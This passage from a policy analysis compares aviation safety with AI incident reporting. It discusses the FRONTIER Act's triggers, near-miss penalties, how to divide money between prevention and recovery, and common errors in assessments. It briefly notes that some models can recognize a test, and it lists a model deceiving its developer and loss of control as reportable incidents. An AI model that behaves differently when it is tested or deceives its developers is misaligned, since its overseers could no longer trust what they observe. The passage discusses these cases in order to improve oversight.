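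None of this shows how much of the improvement came from reporting or evacuation rules, because engines, radar and weather forecasts improved over the same decades. Learning from failures is also harder in AI, because developers replace models within months and some models can recognize a test, whereas an aircraft model stays in service for decades and behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. The parts of aviation safety that carry over best to AI are investigators who don't work for the company, reports that competitors can read, and separate rules for surviving accidents.

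The US bills adopt some of this. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to report theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of these four triggers don't require harm, and that the deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

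Bureau of AI reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. This could make it harder to learn from near misses if developers are penalized for the near miss itself, because they would have more reason to keep quiet. Aviation's protection for pilots was meant to avoid that problem. A penalty for failing to report a near miss would instead give developers more reason to come forward. A law can still punish recklessness, as aviation does, without fining a company for an honest report.

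### Dividing effort and money

A law like the revised one needs people and money for recovery, but current policy gives recovery little attention. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as capability tests and conditions for release, and neglect how organizations would respond together when prevention fails. This finding is about what the policies contain and doesn't measure spending.

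Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. When a company prepares for a shared emergency, everyone benefits but that company pays. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment limits what they can do later. These incentives would explain why companies still neglect recovery even if prevention has not taken money from it.

The proposed remedy is a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger that response. A public authority could then find gaps, such as ten companies counting on the same backup. The registry would cost far less than spare computing power, but nobody has tried one for AI, and companies might file plans they don't intend to follow.

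A fund's label doesn't show how much of its money is for recovery. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation says its $25 billion pledge is for "societal resilience in the age of AI", but the pledge also covers other causes. More than 50 experts gave Woollaston their views on AI resilience, and they could not entirely agree on what it means. The same fund could pay for finding software flaws before attackers do, which is prevention, and for restoring a hospital's records, which is recovery.

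Cutting the number of failures by 10% reduces total harm as much as cutting the harm of each failure by 10%, so money should go wherever the next 10% cut costs least. Suppose a government spends $90 million on prevention and $10 million on recovery, and each doubling of either budget reduces yearly harm by 10%. Spending another $10 million on recovery doubles that budget and cuts harm by 10%. Spending it on prevention instead raises that budget by only 11% and cuts harm by about 1.6%.

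Spending on recovery, the neglected side, does much better in this example, but only because the example assumes that prevention and recovery respond equally well to funding. Money for recovery could achieve less if there are no trained people to hire. Mengesha also accepts that prevention is still the better choice for existential risk. A government should therefore first set aside money to prevent irrecoverable failures, then use this comparison to divide the rest.

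### Common errors

Most mistakes in an assessment like this one leave a trace in the document itself.

| Error | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Treating fewer failures as less harm | The benefit is a percentage of incidents, with no figure for harm | Ask how many severe incidents the measure stops |
| Blaming the measure for suppression bias | The only evidence of backfiring is a worse average failure | Compare severe failures with and without the measure |
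| Counting one delay twice | The wait for approval appears under both central control and safeguards | List each cause of delay once, with its hours |
| Leaving out ordered withdrawals | Outages count only when they are accidental | Add the chance and length of a withdrawal order |
| Calling every catastrophe irrecoverable | The estimate of irrecoverable risk rests on a legal threshold such as $1 billion | Ask what people could still restore afterwards |
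| Comparing the measure with an ideal world | Every customer is assumed to have several independent providers without it | Describe the market as it would probably be |
| Trusting an untried backup | The plan names a substitute but no date when anyone last used it | Run the switch at full load |
| Hiding guesses in a precise total | There is one final figure and no range | Show which inputs would change the verdict |

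The last error is the easiest to miss, because a total like 2.2 units looks like a finding. If *m* could be anything from 2 to 8, the original law causes between 2.4 and 9.6 units of recoverable harm a year, so it could be a clear improvement or a serious mistake. The assessment is then useful for identifying the question whose answer would narrow that range most. For this law, the question is whether a provider may repair its model without waiting for permission.
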